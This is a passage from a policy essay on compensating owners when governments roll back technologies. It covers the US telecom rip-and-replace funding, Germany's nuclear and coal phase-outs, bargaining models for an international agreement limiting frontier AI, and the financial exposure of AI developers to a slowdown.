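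Congress did not close the gap until 23 December 2024, when it allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Anounces Additional Congressional Funding for the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks*. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100 percent. The rest went to Level 3, a larger company that the FCC had earlier turned away for lack of funds, and covered 29.79 percent of its approved costs.

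The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction that had raised $3.57 billion, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports. The public still bore the programme's cost, even though the money came from the winning bidders, because the government could have used it for something else.

Full funding came with a one-year deadline of 8 May 2026. By mid-June, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects (42 percent) as finished. The increase since December was probably smaller than Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) suggests. It compares the 53 with 13 in December, but the outlet had earlier described those 13 as having started the closing paperwork, a later stage that 22 projects had entered by June.

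The FCC gave 30 carriers up to six more months and refused two applicants that had not explained their delays in enough detail, one of them a school district. Half of the first 26 extensions were for late deliveries, and seven were for slow permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). One carrier found a migratory bird's nest on a pole, and another, in Alaska, had to bring in materials by barge and then helicopter.

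Money alone could not have solved these problems, but the delay in full funding probably made some of them worse. Most of the carriers faced the same deadline, so they sought the same equipment and crews at once. About 35 percent of the carriers that filed progress reports in spring 2026 had trouble getting equipment, up from 17 percent six months earlier. If Congress had paid in full in 2022, the carriers could have spread their orders over several years.

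In July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of that year, and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027 at their own expense. Like the Montreal Protocol's grace periods, a long deadline can partly replace payment, in this case because owners can use most of an asset's value before they have to scrap it. The British order also mainly affected large national operators. The same order might have bankrupted an American carrier with a few thousand customers, the kind of company Congress was trying to help, and left its area without a network.

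### Why Germany paid for its nuclear exit

Germany closed its nuclear power stations by law and argued about compensation afterwards. In 2002 parliament first decided on a gradual exit. It set no closing dates but limited how much more electricity each plant could produce, and owners could transfer a plant's allowance to a newer plant. In December 2010 a new government increased the allowances by an average of about 12 years' production per plant. Three months later a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. In July 2011 parliament cancelled the increase and, for the first time, set fixed closing dates.

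E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall sued, arguing that the law amounted to expropriation. Their claims came to about €19 billion, according to a newspaper report that Clean Energy Wire cites.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains why the judges rejected most of the case. Expropriation requires someone to acquire the property, and nobody had. Parliament could restrict the use of power stations, especially such dangerous ones, as long as it balanced the public interest fairly against the owners' interests. It could also take back the 2010 increase without paying, because the companies had done nothing to earn it and had had little time to rely on it.

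The law failed on two narrower points. Two of the companies could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates, although parliament had granted these as compensation for the original exit. Companies had also invested in their plants between 8 December 2010, when parliament voted for the increase, and 16 March 2011, when the government suspended it. Parliament had encouraged that spending and could not simply let it go to waste. A similar claim by an AI developer in the United States would fall under American law, which has its own rules, but the German court's distinction is useful. The court protected investments that companies made in reliance on a government's promise far more than profits they had merely hoped for.

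Parliament failed to fix the law by the court's deadline of June 2018. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) records that the new version had never taken effect. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON.

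The total was about an eighth of the reported claims. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including an international arbitration case that Vattenfall had brought against Germany, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Vattenfall's chief executive called the deal "acceptable to us", according to S&P Global. The money ended a decade of litigation, but it cannot have bought the closure of most of the plants, which had already shut. The settlement left the final closing date at the end of 2022, although the energy crisis later kept the last three plants running until April 2023.

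### Auctions for hard coal

For coal, the government tried to agree on terms in advance. A law of August 2020 required all coal-fired power stations to close by 2038. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021) lists the alternatives Germany considered, including ordering the plants to close without compensation. Germany rejected that option because it would have interfered more strongly with the owners' property rights, an understandable worry while the nuclear dispute was still unsettled.

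Hard-coal power stations can import their fuel, and each can close without much effect on the others. The government therefore planned yearly auctions from 2020 to 2026, in which owners named the payment they wanted for closing. Plants that remained after the auctions would have to close without compensation.

The auctions had a ceiling on bids, which fell over time. The invented figures below, in thousands of euros per megawatt of capacity, show how a falling ceiling reveals the price at which an owner will close a plant. In this example, the government accepts every bid up to the ceiling, the auctions are a year apart, and any plant still open a year after the fourth auction must close without compensation.

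| Auction | Ceiling | Loss from waiting a year | Yearly profit of owners who sell now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | Under 10 |
| Second | 90 | 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Third | 70 | 30 | 20 to 30 |
| Fourth | 40 | 40 | 30 to 40 |
| Forced closure | 0 | – | Over 40 |

For example, if a plant earns 15 a year, waiting from the first auction to the second gains its owner 15 in profit and loses 10 from the lower ceiling, so the owner waits. Waiting another year would again gain 15 but lose 20, so the owner sells in the second auction. From this, the government can tell that the plant earns between 10 and 20 a year. It can then estimate that, with three years left before forced closure, the lowest payment the owner would have accepted was between 30 and 60, a range that contains the true figure of 45.

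But the owner receives 90. The falling ceiling has revealed the price but hasn't lowered the payment to it. To lower the payment, the government has to buy less capacity than owners offer, so that they compete on price as China's CFC producers did.

Plants that lose money are a problem even in a competitive auction. Their owners would close them for nothing, so they can undercut other bidders and still profit. An auction that accepts the lowest bids will tend to pay first for the closures that were most likely to happen anyway. This keeps the price per megawatt low, but the auction may achieve less than it seems to.

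### Negotiated sums for lignite

Lignite, or brown coal, contains too little energy to be worth transporting far, so the power stations sit beside the mines that supply them. Closing a power station changes the plans for its mine and for every other plant that depends on that mine. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90 percent of lignite capacity. That was too few owners for real competition, so the government negotiated instead and promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

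European Union rules restrict state aid, meaning subsidies that favour particular companies, so Germany had to show the European Commission that it was not overpaying. Its consultants estimated each plant's profits with and without the closure law, discounting future sums by 7.5 percent a year because money due later is worth less today. On this basis, RWE would lose €1.525 billion in profits and receive compensation worth €1.337 billion.

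The result depended heavily on four plants that were due to close after 2030. In the model, they could have run until as late as 2061 without the law. Leaving them out reduced RWE's lost profits to €0.64 billion, less than half of the compensation. The model's long-range carbon prices came from a 2018 forecast of $25 a tonne in 2025 and $43 in 2040. European power stations must buy an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and in 2022 allowances cost €81 on average. Burning lignite emits so much carbon dioxide that this price could have closed the plants long before 2061.

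In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest plants in 2030 instead of 2038. In exchange, two older plants could run for another 15 months to save gas during the energy crisis. RWE's total compensation stayed at €2.6 billion, but Germany would pay it in 10 instalments instead of 15, which makes it worth about a tenth more at Germany's own discount rate. In effect, Germany paid a little more for the earlier exit.

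Germany also submitted a new calculation of RWE's losses, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) describes.

| | First calculation | Calculation of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with lost profits | Included plants closing after 2030 | Eight plants closing by March 2025 |
| Last year of lost profits | Up to 2061 | 2026 |
| Lost profits, discounted | €1.525 billion | About €2.2 billion |
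| Compensation, discounted | €1.337 billion | €1.7 billion |
| Compensation, total | €2.6 billion | €2.6 billion |

The first calculation relied mainly on the distant future of the newer plants, and the second on a few years of crisis profits at much older ones. Both justified the same €2.6 billion, which suggests that the two sides had settled on the figure by bargaining before the consultants did their work.

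### Would the plants have closed anyway?

Environmental groups and smaller energy companies told the European Commission that most lignite plants were old, paid off and losing money, so Germany was paying for closures that the market would have brought about anyway. They also argued that the promise of compensation gave owners a reason to keep unprofitable plants open, and pointed to LEAG plants that would close a year later than their previous owner, Vattenfall, had planned. Some critics said that Britain and the Netherlands had found other ways to end coal power, such as emission limits.

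RWE and LEAG replied that the law had damaged their property and that the payments did not cover their losses. RWE cited the ruling on the nuclear exit as a precedent. Its opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same ruling. They relied on a 2018 paper by parliament's research service, which found that Germany could in principle close old, paid-off plants without compensation.

The critics were largely right that the plants were old. Thirteen of RWE's 16 plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and 14 would have been fully written off by the closing dates in the original law. But a plant that has been written off can still make money, so we can't infer from its age when it would have closed.

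The answer also depends on which year's electricity prices one uses. German electricity cost an average of €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020, when the companies were negotiating, and €235.4 in 2022. In December 2023 the European Commission ruled that the payment to RWE was state aid but allowed it. Modern Power Systems reports that the Commission considered the aid necessary because the plants were profitable at the time and RWE needed an incentive to close them. That was a reasonable view of the market after 2021, but it is little evidence of whether the price was fair when Germany agreed to it. A fixed sum promised years in advance is partly a bet on energy prices, and Germany's looked much more generous in 2020 than two years later.

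RWE could also claim for the added cost of restoring its mines. Consultants estimated that early closure would raise this cost by €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion, mostly because Germany wanted to preserve the Hambach forest next to one of the mines. Critics warned that public money might pay for restoration that the company was already obliged to do. The extra cost of changing the plans seems a legitimate claim, though the consultants admitted that RWE knew far more about its mines than they did.

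LEAG waited longer for approval, which the European Commission gave in November 2025, finding no overcompensation, according to Clean Energy Wire. The compensation covers certain fixed costs, including help for employees who need new work, plus lost profits calculated by a formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. About €1.2 billion is for the social costs and the mines, World Energy reports, so the formula determines less than a third of the total. The formula should work better than RWE's fixed sum if it uses prices close to each closing date, because LEAG would then receive little or nothing for a plant that had stopped making money.

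### What the compensation bought

The payments secured the lignite companies' consent to the closures. Their contract bars them from suing, whereas the nuclear companies spent a decade in court. RWE closed six units on schedule between December 2020 and December 2022, before it had received any money. A promise written into law was enough for it to go ahead, although the final payment depended on approval from the European Commission.

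The evidence that compensation speeds up rollback is weaker. Germany closed its nuclear plants fastest, and it ordered those closures without agreeing on compensation. The coal agreement originally let RWE's newest plants run until 2038, but RWE later gave up eight of those years for a quicker payment schedule and some extra operation at two old plants. Either those years were never worth much, or the crisis profits made up for losing them. The American programme made little progress with part payment and a good deal more with full payment, after which supplies and permits limited the pace. Compensation seems to speed up rollback mainly when the owner can't afford to act without it.

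Consent was also expensive. Germany promised the lignite companies €4.35 billion and settled with the nuclear companies for €2.4 billion after a long fight. The cases differ too much to compare directly, because the nuclear owners had already received their 2002 allowances as compensation. Still, a government that pays before a court has ruled may pay for rights the company does not have. But paying early also avoids years of uncertainty, and losing in court could cost more than settling.

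Companies learn from each payout, as RWE's use of the nuclear precedent shows. The critics' worry about old lignite plants also applies to telecoms, where a small carrier that expects the government to cover the cost of a future ban has less reason to avoid a cheap but risky supplier. Both effects are hard to measure because neither plant owners nor carriers will admit to them. The German court's ruling limits the problem for new investments, since companies that spend money after a government announces an exit have a much weaker claim to get it back. It does less about old plants, whose owners can keep them open with very little investment while they wait for an offer.

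## What could be offered to states in an agreement limiting AI

No government can order another to stop training AI models the way Germany could order its power companies to close their plants, and some states may want compensation for accepting limits. Researchers have worked out several possible offers. The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have so far agreed only to exchange views and set up a channel for reporting emergencies.

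### What a state would be selling

A limit on frontier training, the process that produces the most capable general-purpose models, would be the most expensive to buy. It would mainly bind the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Under a common ceiling, the United States would lose its lead because it would have to stop while China caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts that lead at around seven months. It could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how fast AI improves and what a country could do with more capable models before the other had them.

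Inspection would affect many more countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under it, nobody could keep computing capacity equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach universities and medium-sized companies in countries that have never trained a frontier model. Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets.

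A country without a frontier programme could promise not to start one. It would lose little at first, but it would give up the option of building one later and accept dependence on foreign systems. The *Blueprint* argues that a group of "bridge powers" could build frontier models together and must do so to protect their sovereignty. If that is right, their promise not to try is worth paying for, and they would ask for a larger payment than countries with no prospect of building such models.

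### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Most of the proposed payments are forms of *benefit sharing*, which means sharing the resources used to build advanced AI, access to it, or the profits from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how each might work. A state can share resources such as chips, data, skilled people and training methods, which help the recipient build its own systems. It can share access to finished models, which is easier to arrange but leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. Or it can share money from company profits or taxes, which the recipient can spend as it likes, though it gains no say over the technology.

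In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from *power sharing*, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Monitored use of an American model would be a benefit, while a copy of the model, offensive military technology or a veto over how the United States deploys its systems would be a share of power. The two overlap, since a large enough payment that nobody can take back also makes a state more powerful. Justen thinks benefits alone would probably not persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work, because the United States would keep full control of the technology and could later break its promises.

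What happens after a breach also differs from one benefit to another.

| What the recipient gets | If the recipient breaks the agreement | Does it help to build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The payer can stop future payments but cannot easily recover past ones | Indirectly |
| Use of a model over the internet | The payer can cut it off at once | Little, if the payer monitors use |
| Computing time in the payer's data centres | The payer can cut it off at once | Only if the payer allows training |
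| Chips | The recipient keeps them until they wear out | Yes, in large numbers |
| A copy of a model | The recipient keeps it | Yes |
| Training methods and expertise | The recipient keeps them | Yes |
| A promise of military protection | The payer can withdraw it | No |

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, warns that a recipient could leave an agreement and keep the shared chips and models. The payer therefore has a reason to offer only what it can cut off. But such access is worth less to the recipient, because the payer could cut it off even if the recipient complied, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing.

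Better hardware might let a payer hand over chips and still withdraw much of their value later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how their owner uses them and enforce agreed rules. If an approved group did not renew the rules, the chips could stop working or switch to a more restricted mode. The design is only a proposal, though, and a state with good engineers would have a strong incentive to try to defeat these protections.

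### A fund for countries without frontier programmes

O'Keefe proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from outsiders. The states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes aimed especially at poorer members. Each recipient could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for its people, and cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software.

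This is close to the design of the Montreal Protocol, whose Multilateral Fund pays the incremental costs of compliance. The same approach would work for some of the costs of an AI agreement. A small country would need staff to license data centres, trace imported chips and host inspectors, just as it needed an ozone office and trained customs officers. MIRI Technical Governance Team members expect small countries to hesitate over monitoring costs, which are large relative to their economies, and propose that wealthier countries share them. An auditor could check claims for these costs, but not the value of a country's lost chance to become an AI power, which most countries would never have pursued.

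Access to AI models is an awkward form of payment because countries can already get much of it. Clare, Manning and Dennis, who summarise the Dennis report, point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced ones is falling quickly. If a government can buy a model today and download something similar next year, a promise of access is worth only the money it saves that government.

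Access is more valuable as a reward if outsiders cannot have it. Both O'Keefe and the MIRI team would deny chips to states outside their agreements, and the MIRI team would also ban imports of AI services developed there. This could work like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. But many supporters of benefit sharing want AI to raise incomes in poor countries, and they would find it hard to defend withholding medical or farming systems from one because its government had not signed.

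Like the light-water reactors promised to North Korea, chips can also be used for the activity an agreement is meant to limit. The reactors could have made plutonium, and a data centre that runs models for hospitals can often train new ones. Justen cites Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, as a case where such benefits may have helped weapons spread. It is safer to offer finished applications that run in someone else's data centre. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States support such applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute.

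That would be paid substitution, and like the coal plants in Siberia, it works when the holder wants what the technology produces. A country that wants better hospitals or more productive factories may accept it, but one that wants independence from American and Chinese companies would have less reason to, because the substitute would leave it dependent on them.

A generous fund could also encourage the programmes it was meant to prevent. Justen expects that some states might speed up their AI work to have something to sell. To discourage this, an AI fund could set a cut-off date, as the ozone fund did, and count only the chips a country owned before negotiations began. This would work only if someone had counted the chips by then.

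Some countries without frontier programmes are in a much stronger bargaining position. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, according to O'Keefe, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. An agreement that denies chips to outsiders depends on these suppliers and reduces their sales. Justen suggests that the United States could offer Taiwan more protection and money in return for secure supplies and tighter controls on competitors. This would be a separate bargain with a few indispensable partners, and the price would depend little on how poor they are.

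### Who would pay whom between the United States and China

The United States and China can afford to run their own customs services, and no third party is rich enough to pay them both, so any side payment to one would have to come from the other.

The MIRI draft would require major concessions from both the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps performed by a computer) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and that limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which is already in public use, took about four times the upper limit. The draft would ban training new models on that scale, but existing models could stay in service. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. They could offer other states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure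 in return for joining, and impose sanctions if those incentives failed.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and do without useful new systems, perhaps for decades. They write that the two powers' strategic interests "must be accommodated" but do not specify a payment from one to the other. In their view, neither government would need one if it understood the danger, because stopping would be in its own interest. They also accept that neither was worried enough in 2025. Payment matters most when a government takes the danger seriously but still thinks it might do better by racing.

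Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of that situation. It treats the decision as a game between two states and has four variables:

- **U(C)** is what a state gains when both keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- **U(W)** is what a state gains by winning the race without a catastrophe, measured against U(C).
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
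- **P(W | D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect. For a state that has not yet joined, it is the chance of winning from outside.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state does better inside the agreement when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < U(C).

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom) as reasonable values. The left side is then 1.35 times the chance of winning, so a state should cooperate as long as that chance is below 74 percent. Once two evenly matched states have joined, inspectors who detect cheating quickly can probably keep a cheater's chance of winning below 74 percent. Getting states to join is harder, because one may start well ahead.

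Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, which is more than 1, so it refuses to join. With U(W) at 1.5, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six. Aarne and Petrie are right that a leader with these odds might still join on plausible assumptions, but it would not join on the values they chose.

The laggard, by contrast, has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it, while an agreement is worth 1. If it makes a concession worth 0.1, the leader gets 1.1 from the agreement and joins, and the laggard keeps 0.9, which is still far more than it would get from racing. Any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 leaves both states better off than racing. The lower limit is the leader's participation constraint, and the upper limit is the laggard's.

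The table applies the model to other values, assuming that the leader gains as much from a concession as the laggard loses by making it. The leader's chance of winning is 80 percent in every case.

| U(W) | P(doom) | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the laggard | Concession that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.24 | None needed |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.73 |
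| 2 | 0.1 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.16 | 0.54 | None is enough |

In the last row, the leader wants at least 1.16 and the laggard will give up at most 0.46. More generally, the agreement is worth 2 to the two states combined, while a race has only one winner. They can agree on a side payment only if the combined value of racing, U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), is below 2, regardless of how large the leader's advantage is.

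The answer therefore depends heavily on U(W), which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie say it would lie between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with what it had. They use 1.5 as a compromise. Their figure for P(doom) draws on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the survey's figure because a race without coordination should be more dangerous.

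Aarne and Petrie's treatment of defeat is also too simple, as they acknowledge, because a government would surely rather lose to a rival than see everyone die. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the value of racing in the 1.5 and 0.1 case rises to about 1.13 for the leader and 0.49 for the laggard. A bargain is still possible, but the range of acceptable concessions shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.51.

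### Plan A and China's interest in a deal

In this model the laggard pays the leader, but the best-known recent plan seems to send benefits from the leader to the laggard. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its widely read forecast *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. AI companies have to make their research public, and the two governments try to make most progress come from more compute, which they can monitor, instead of better algorithms. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the slowdown would still allow economic growth "roughly doubling every year", so both countries could expect to become much richer without a race.

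Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A wins China over with things Washington would refuse to give: access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. An agreement that kept a decisive American advantage would be easier to sell in Washington, but Beijing would see it as containment. This objection fits the model well, since a deal that improves the laggard's position lowers the value of cooperation to the leader, the party that needed persuading. Plan A makes sense for Washington if it thinks that a race is very dangerous or that it is likely to lose its lead anyway.

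Plan A also doesn't settle how the two governments would decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on an online forum, discusses a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban covering both countries. The plan would also let each side destroy the other's AI data centres, but doing so would mean losing its own. The critic argues that governments would not accept this risk without rules for settling disputes before they reach that point. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips might gain from triggering the destruction.

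One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought open research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. That may be right, but the value of the deal remains uncertain, because a state cannot tell what it is being paid to give up if future rules will depend on who has more bargaining power at the time.

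The same critic doubts China would want a deal at all. Plan A assumes that by 2029 China will see itself falling behind and fear domination. The critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. China already leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies. A rising, confident China might not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat, even if it does need one.

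The author conceded that if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this would "significantly" undermine the argument that China would want a deal. But if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want one, because the side that is falling behind generally has more to gain from stopping the race. In the model, the leader's chance of winning then falls towards 50 percent, racing becomes worth about 0.68 to each side, and both should join the agreement without payment.

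This is a good reply to the claim that no deal is possible, but not to the worry about mistaken beliefs. If each government thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each values racing at 1.08 and expects the other to pay, so no concession can satisfy both. In that case, better information about each other's progress might help them reach an agreement more than a larger offer would.

### Promises to a state that has fallen behind

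A leader might instead ask others to hold back while it keeps developing AI, and offer to share the gains with them after it has won. Justen considers a version of this in which competitors stop their riskiest work in return for benefits such as narrow defensive AI systems, and the secure leader uses the extra time to make its own systems safe.

Advanced AI might give one state so much more wealth and military power than the others that it could break any promise with little consequence. Justen adds that believing this could happen is enough to make the others refuse a deal that would have benefited everyone. A state that had stopped its AI programme years earlier could have as little leverage as Ukraine had once its warheads were gone.

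*Escrow* is one possible safeguard. Each side deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it defects. In the model's first case of refusal, a leader should stay in the agreement if it would forfeit more than 0.08 by racing. But if the leader has already built a decisive system and avoided catastrophe, leaving is worth 1.5 and staying is worth 1, so the forfeit would have to exceed 0.5 to keep the leader in. The deposit would also have to be something a newly dominant state still wanted and could not seize, and a bank account is unlikely to meet either condition.

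Small, reversible steps protect both sides better at the start. Justen suggests that China could halt its frontier work without dismantling its programme, much as North Korea kept its reactor, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. The threat to restart is useful only if the United States has not moved far ahead in the meantime, so it would have to slow down as well. The MIRI draft also proceeds in stages, starting with confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows.

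Recipients would be safer still if the leader needed their continuing consent. Finke describes proposals in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. Aarne and Petrie note that in their chip system, a group of states could refuse to renew the rules that keep the chips running, and that some might use this to demand a fair division of benefits. Such power sharing would give the recipient something to withhold for as long as the leader depended on the chips. But a state that found a way around these controls would gain a larger advantage than under ordinary inspections, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

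Without such keys, Finke expects that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters to a state that expects to keep trading with others, but it is unclear how much a state with very advanced AI would still gain from trade. Agreements also need a lawful way out, since governments are reluctant to sign without one. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. The MIRI team proposes 12 months, during which the departing state must help to neutralise its large clusters. The longer period better protects the remaining states, but a state that feared being overtaken might not wait for it to end.

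These weaknesses are a reason to prefer an agreement that holds both powers back over one that lets the leader finish first and share afterwards. While the limits hold, neither state gains a large enough lead to ignore its promises, and each can stop cooperating if the other stops paying, protections that are missing when payment is due only after one state has won.

### Talks and chip exports in late 2026

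The United States and China are still far from discussing what either might offer the other to limit AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue but otherwise described it in similar terms (both statements are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

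The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that, at the time of the summit, they had not said which incidents would count or what information they would share. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each country would first have to make its own companies report incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in the same article that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship, partly because China is not so far behind the United States that it has stopped believing it can catch up.

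The summit did cover things that two large economies can trade. InfoCom reports progress towards lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and continuing talks on American worries about shortages of Chinese rare earths. A country that is behind in AI could offer the leader reliable supplies of rare earths as a concession, but neither government has publicly tied them to a limit on AI.

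Advanced chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer, and Washington has treated them as a bargaining asset with other countries. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration divided the world into three groups with different access to American chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to replace it with something simpler. Washington treats China differently. *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, noted that the US government limited China's supply of the most capable chips and argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. VOA describes Trump as opposed to sharing the American lead with China.

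Selling China more chips in return for a limit on training would give it the means to break that limit, so the exchange could make sense only if inspectors could see how China used the chips or if the chips themselves enforced the limit. The offer may also lose value over time. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and although the MIRI team thinks progress is slow, each advance reduces what Beijing would give up for American chips.

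## Compensating AI developers for slowing or stopping work

A government that agreed to limit frontier AI would have to impose the limit on its own companies, much as Germany did with its power plants. AI developers have sold shares, leased chips and borrowed money on the expectation of better models, so a slowdown would cost many people money. A government could pay for those losses, or it could let developers recover some of the money by selling computing capacity they would otherwise have used for research.

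### Who would lose from a slowdown

Shareholders have the most at stake. Anthropic's November 2026 IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar rights, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That was more than 18 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion. A slowdown that cut the valuation by a tenth would cost shareholders $150 billion. Anthropic also had no profits to offset the loss. Its latest quarterly operating margin was minus 3 percent, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

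Many employees are also shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, and The Paypers (*Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026) expects the listing to make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. Yet not all employees oppose a slowdown. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown.

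Anthropic's lenders and suppliers are exposed to it in several ways. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Google has promised to cover $19 billion of Anthropic's data-centre leases if the company becomes insolvent. Anthropic can also pay Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes, at an interest rate that rises from 9 to 13 percent if its revenue misses agreed conditions. A slowdown that hurt sales would therefore also raise its borrowing costs.

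Customers probably have less to lose. *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), an opinion article in The National, argues that most businesses are far from exhausting the AI they already have. It cites a survey in which 88 percent of organisations used AI somewhere in 2025, but the use of AI agents was below 10 percent in almost every business function. The argument is persuasive for an ordinary office, but a laboratory hoping the next model will help it find a drug would lose something no existing product can replace.

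### The size of the commitments

America's biggest technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Much of that spending depends on contracts with a few developers.

The best-known figure for one developer comes from Reuters, which saw Anthropic's confidential prospectus. It reported on 29 September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of this spending, or would have to pay it whether or not it used the capacity, according to the Reuters text published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

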